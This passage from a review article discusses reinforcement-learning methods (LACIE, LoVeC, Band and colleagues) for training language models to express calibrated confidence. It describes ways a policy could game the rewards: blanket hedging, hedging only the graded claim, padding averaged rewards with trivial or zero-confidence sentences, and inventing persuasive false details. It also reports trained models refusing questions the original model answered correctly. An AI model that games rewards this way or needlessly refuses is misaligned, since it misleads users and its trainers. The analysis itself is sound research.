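Blanket hedging has already led developers to add a penalty to image-captioning rewards. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a judge compares the claims in captions, and a policy could try to avoid being wrong by writing "a red or orange car". The method therefore multiplies the reward $R$ by a discount:

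$$R \leftarrow R\,\exp\!\big(-c\,\max(0,\,n_{\text{amb}} - n_{\text{free}})\big)$$

Here $n_{\text{amb}}$ is the number of ambiguous phrases, $n_{\text{free}}$ is the number allowed without penalty, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. Longer captions get a larger allowance. If $c$ were 0.2, three phrases over the allowance would cut the reward by 45%. The penalty counts phrases whether or not the doubt is justified, so a policy could still use its whole allowance to hedge about things it can see clearly.

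A reader-based reward discourages blanket hedging without counting hedges. If the policy has two candidate answers and is 90% sure of one, conveying that confidence gets an average reward of −0.33, while presenting them as equally likely gets −0.69. Band and colleagues also checked that their low ECE didn't come from giving every answer the same confidence. The readers' forecasts covered a wide range and stayed close to the actual accuracy across that range.

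Uniform hedging couldn't have produced the AUC gains in LACIE or the rank correlations in LoVeC either.

A policy can also avoid unsupported claims by saying less. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that rewards that strictly penalized unsupported claims made long answers better supported, but the answers left out more useful content. They also wrote a rubric for each question listing the points that a good answer must or may include. Rewarding only those points made answers more complete but less well supported.

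### Hedging only where the grader looks

The training requests used by Band and colleagues make clear which claim matters. If the request is for a paragraph about the gene most commonly mutated in Tay–Sachs disease, the reader will have to name the gene. In one sample, the policy began by giving a 70% chance to the right gene and 30% to another, then used looser phrases such as "I believe". A paragraph about a Formula 1 designer ended by saying it was certain that he had "a profound impact", a claim too vague to carry much risk.

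The biography test is a useful check because it scored every objective claim in a task the policy hadn't trained on. The policy's ECE was 0.27, far better than the 0.60 of the model trained only for correctness but much worse than the 0.11 on trivia. So careful hedging carried over to claims that the training reward hadn't targeted, though less well. The higher accuracy is less impressive, because Band and colleagues attribute gains of this kind to a larger share of less precise claims.

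LACIE checks only the short answer extracted from each response. If that answer is right, the training does not penalize false supporting details, which may help persuade the listener. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that models often invent such details, including memories of seeing a film in the cinema. After training, the model added more detail to its right answers, which makes the failure to check those details more worrying.

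LoVeC scores every sentence and averages the scores, so padding can raise the reward. A sentence with a 70% chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.61 when the policy states 70% confidence. Adding three obvious truths with full confidence raises the average to −0.15. Adding three false sentences with zero confidence would raise it by the same amount, because the main reward doesn't penalise falsehood itself. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* accordingly describes accuracy as secondary in this method.

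There is little sign that the models exploited this. Zhang and colleagues report that answers stayed about as long and as factual. They also had the models score fixed texts. On these, the model trained with GRPO had an ECE of 0.025 on the training topics and 0.042 on biographies. Because the models couldn't rewrite these texts, the improvement can't depend on writing easier sentences.

### Hedges and the model's own uncertainty

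Hedges can be accurate on average without reflecting the policy's uncertainty about each answer. For example, a policy might learn that it often gets biomedical questions wrong and hedge all its answers to them equally. This would improve calibration, even though the hedges would depend only on the topic.

The supervised stage used by Band and colleagues bases the confidence expressed in each claim directly on how often the model's own samples make that claim. Reinforcement learning then rewards forecasts of the truth, so the hedges could stop matching the samples. On trivia, the trained policy was about as well calibrated as fresh summaries of eight samples (an expected calibration error of 0.108 against 0.112, where lower is better), and on science questions it was better calibrated (0.213 against 0.295). These averages don't show whether the policy hedged the claims on which its samples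 disagreed.

The best evidence from LACIE is that the original model was substantially less accurate on the questions that the trained model declined, so the refusals followed gaps in its knowledge. In LoVeC, combining the confidence scores with a measure of agreement between sampled answers raised the rank correlation by about 5 points. The scores may contain information that sampling misses, although averaging two noisy measures of the same thing would also raise the correlation.

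*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trains a model to match its hedges to its own uncertainty. The method samples an answer, splits it into assertions, estimates the model's confidence in each and adds a matching hedge. It then trains the model on these texts with supervised learning, aiming not to change what the model asserts. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* uses reinforcement learning to train for faithful hedges.

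Faithfulness and accuracy can require different wording. If a model names Luganville in 95 of 100 samples, a faithful answer has almost no hedge, even though Luganville is wrong. A reward for correctness would favour a hedge in that case if the policy can learn to recognise such mistakes. Faithful hedges are easier to produce without an answer key, but they give users no warning of errors that the model makes consistently.

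### What users give up

Training Mistral-7B with LACIE raised its truthfulness score on TruthfulQA from 0.27 to 0.55 and lowered its informativeness score from 0.99 to 0.90. The trained model also refused some questions that the original had answered correctly. For example, the original correctly named "Upside Down" as a hit from a Diana Ross album, while the trained model replied that it wasn't familiar with her work.

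The drawback was smaller for a larger model already trained to chat. After LACIE, the chat version of Llama3-70B declined to answer 4.6% of questions instead of 2.3%. The simulated listener accepted 87% of its right answers, down from 98%, while the share of accepted answers that were right rose by only three points. A developer would have to decide whether avoiding those errors is worth having more right answers rejected.

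This training can also worsen a model's tone. When asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the trained Mistral-7B gave the right answer with 100% confidence and the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that users may find this off-putting. By contrast, the policy trained by Band and colleagues expresses confidence or doubt in six of the seven sentences of its Formula 1 biography, which makes the biography tiring to read.

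These studies mainly measure calibration, acceptance and informativeness, not which version people would choose. Since raters slightly favour plain answers and many judges penalise hedges, a policy could mislead people less and still lose preference comparisons. Ordinary preference training could then remove its hedges.
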